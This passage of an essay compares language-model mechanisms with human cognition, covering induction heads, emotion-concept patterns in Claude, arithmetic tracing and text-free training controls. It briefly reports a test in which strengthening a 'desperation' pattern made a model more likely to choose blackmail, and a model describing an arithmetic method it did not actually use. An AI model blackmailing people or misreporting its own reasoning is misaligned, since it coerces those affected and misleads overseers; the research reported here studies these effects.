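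Covering a range with overlapping patterns is a common way to represent any quantity, so the similarity to place cells is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. It is better evidence that both systems need to represent their position relative to an edge. Their tasks differ enough that finding the same solution in detail would be surprising.

*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Li Ji-An and colleagues, 2024) draws a parallel between human memory and induction heads. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. If a text contains "lamp, river, coat, spoon" and later "river", an induction head attends to "coat", which helps the model predict that "coat" comes next.

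People who study a list of words and then recall them in any order show a similar tendency. After recalling "river", they often recall a neighbouring word on the list, and more often the next word, "coat", than the previous one, "lamp". The contextual maintenance and retrieval model, an established model of human memory, explains this by linking each word to a slowly changing mental context. In the model, recalling a word brings back its context, which prompts recall of its neighbours.

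Ji-An and colleagues found that this model described the attention patterns of many induction heads well, including the preference for what came next. When they silenced the heads that fitted it best, the language models became worse at using information from earlier in the text. This links a human-like pattern to a job inside the network. But the model describes human behaviour, so the study does not show that brain cells and attention heads carry out the search in the same way.

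Engineers chose the word "attention", but they did not design any head to search in this way. Training to predict text could plausibly have produced the pattern, because when a phrase recurs, the words after it often recur too. Human memory might have the same bias because events in the world also tend to repeat in order.

### What a model can pick up from human writing

Because language models learn from human writing, their likeness to people may come from the text and not from independent convergence. Emotion is a clear example. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 contains patterns for emotions such as desperation, which become active when the emotion is relevant to the text. The patterns are arranged roughly along two dimensions that psychologists use for human feelings, how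 pleasant and how arousing a feeling is. When the researchers strengthened the desperation pattern, the model became more likely to choose blackmail in a test scenario.

Training a model to predict human writing would favor patterns that track emotions, because a desperate character acts differently from a calm one, and a model that tracks emotions will predict the next sentence better. The model would also learn how emotions are arranged from the way people write about them. Suppose that a human-like arrangement has a probability of 0.9 if the patterns do the job of human emotions, and 0.8 if they only help to predict text. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.1, so finding the arrangement raises a starting belief of 10% to about 11%.

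The blackmail result is stronger evidence that the patterns matter inside the model. It doesn't show which job they do, since a good model of desperate characters would also produce desperate behaviour. In people, emotions also change the heartbeat, direct the senses and reset priorities when no words are involved. A language model has no body to regulate, so its patterns could do at most part of the job that emotions do in people.

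The way a language model says it does arithmetic can differ greatly from the way it actually does. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined them to get 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one. It had evidently learned this explanation from human writing, but learned its own procedure by being trained to get answers right.

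The same distinction applies to the J-space. Claude's training text probably includes accounts of how people think, so what it says about its own thinking is poor evidence. The swap experiments mostly avoid this problem because they measure changes in the answers to ordinary questions. Human writing also doesn't specify which patterns in a network should be widely available to its layers. Text could still have shaped the workspace indirectly. It is full of problems that people solved in words, one step after another, and a network that learns to continue such text may come to represent the steps in words.

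### Controls that could separate the explanations

The most direct control is to train a similar network on data that people did not produce. Some experiments have done this, but for simpler structures than the workspace. In 2024 Benjamin Edelman and colleagues trained small transformers on random sequences of symbols that a program generated, using different rules for each sequence. The networks developed a form of induction head that estimated the rules from earlier symbols. This kind of search can therefore develop without human writing, which strengthens the case that the task produces it.

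Kenneth Li and colleagues had earlier trained a transformer on lists of randomly chosen legal moves in the board game Othello. The network developed an internal representation of the board, and altering it changed which moves the network predicted. Dehaene and Naccache mention a similar finding by Adam Karvonen, whose network learned from written records of chess games and represented both the board and the players' skill. A network could learn the board from random legal moves, but it could learn about skill only from games in which skill varied.

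These studies suggest a way to test what produces the workspace. Researchers could train networks on artificial sequences that require several steps of calculation, making some networks use the intermediate results in many different operations and others always use them in the same way. The Jacobian lens would work on such networks because it needs only a list of possible outputs, such as moves or symbols. If a privileged set of patterns appeared mainly in the networks that had to use the results in many ways, that would support task pressure as the cause. If it appeared only after training on human text, the text would be the better explanation.

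Gurnee and colleagues mainly studied large, fully trained models, and they do not know when in training the J-space appears or whether small models have one. They make one testable prediction. If the J-space consists of words because words are all the model can produce, language models that also generate images could develop a visual component in their workspace.

The patterns that Sofroniew and colleagues found represent emotion concepts, which a model could have learned from novels, so a text-free control for emotion would have to look for something else. Researchers could train agents to survive in a simulated environment without any language, then look for internal signals that change many priorities at once, as fear does in animals. The reward-learning programs that anticipated the findings about dopamine in mice learned from video games in much the same way. A signal that arose without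 text, and whose removal disrupted behaviour as it does in animals, would be far better evidence than the patterns found in language models.
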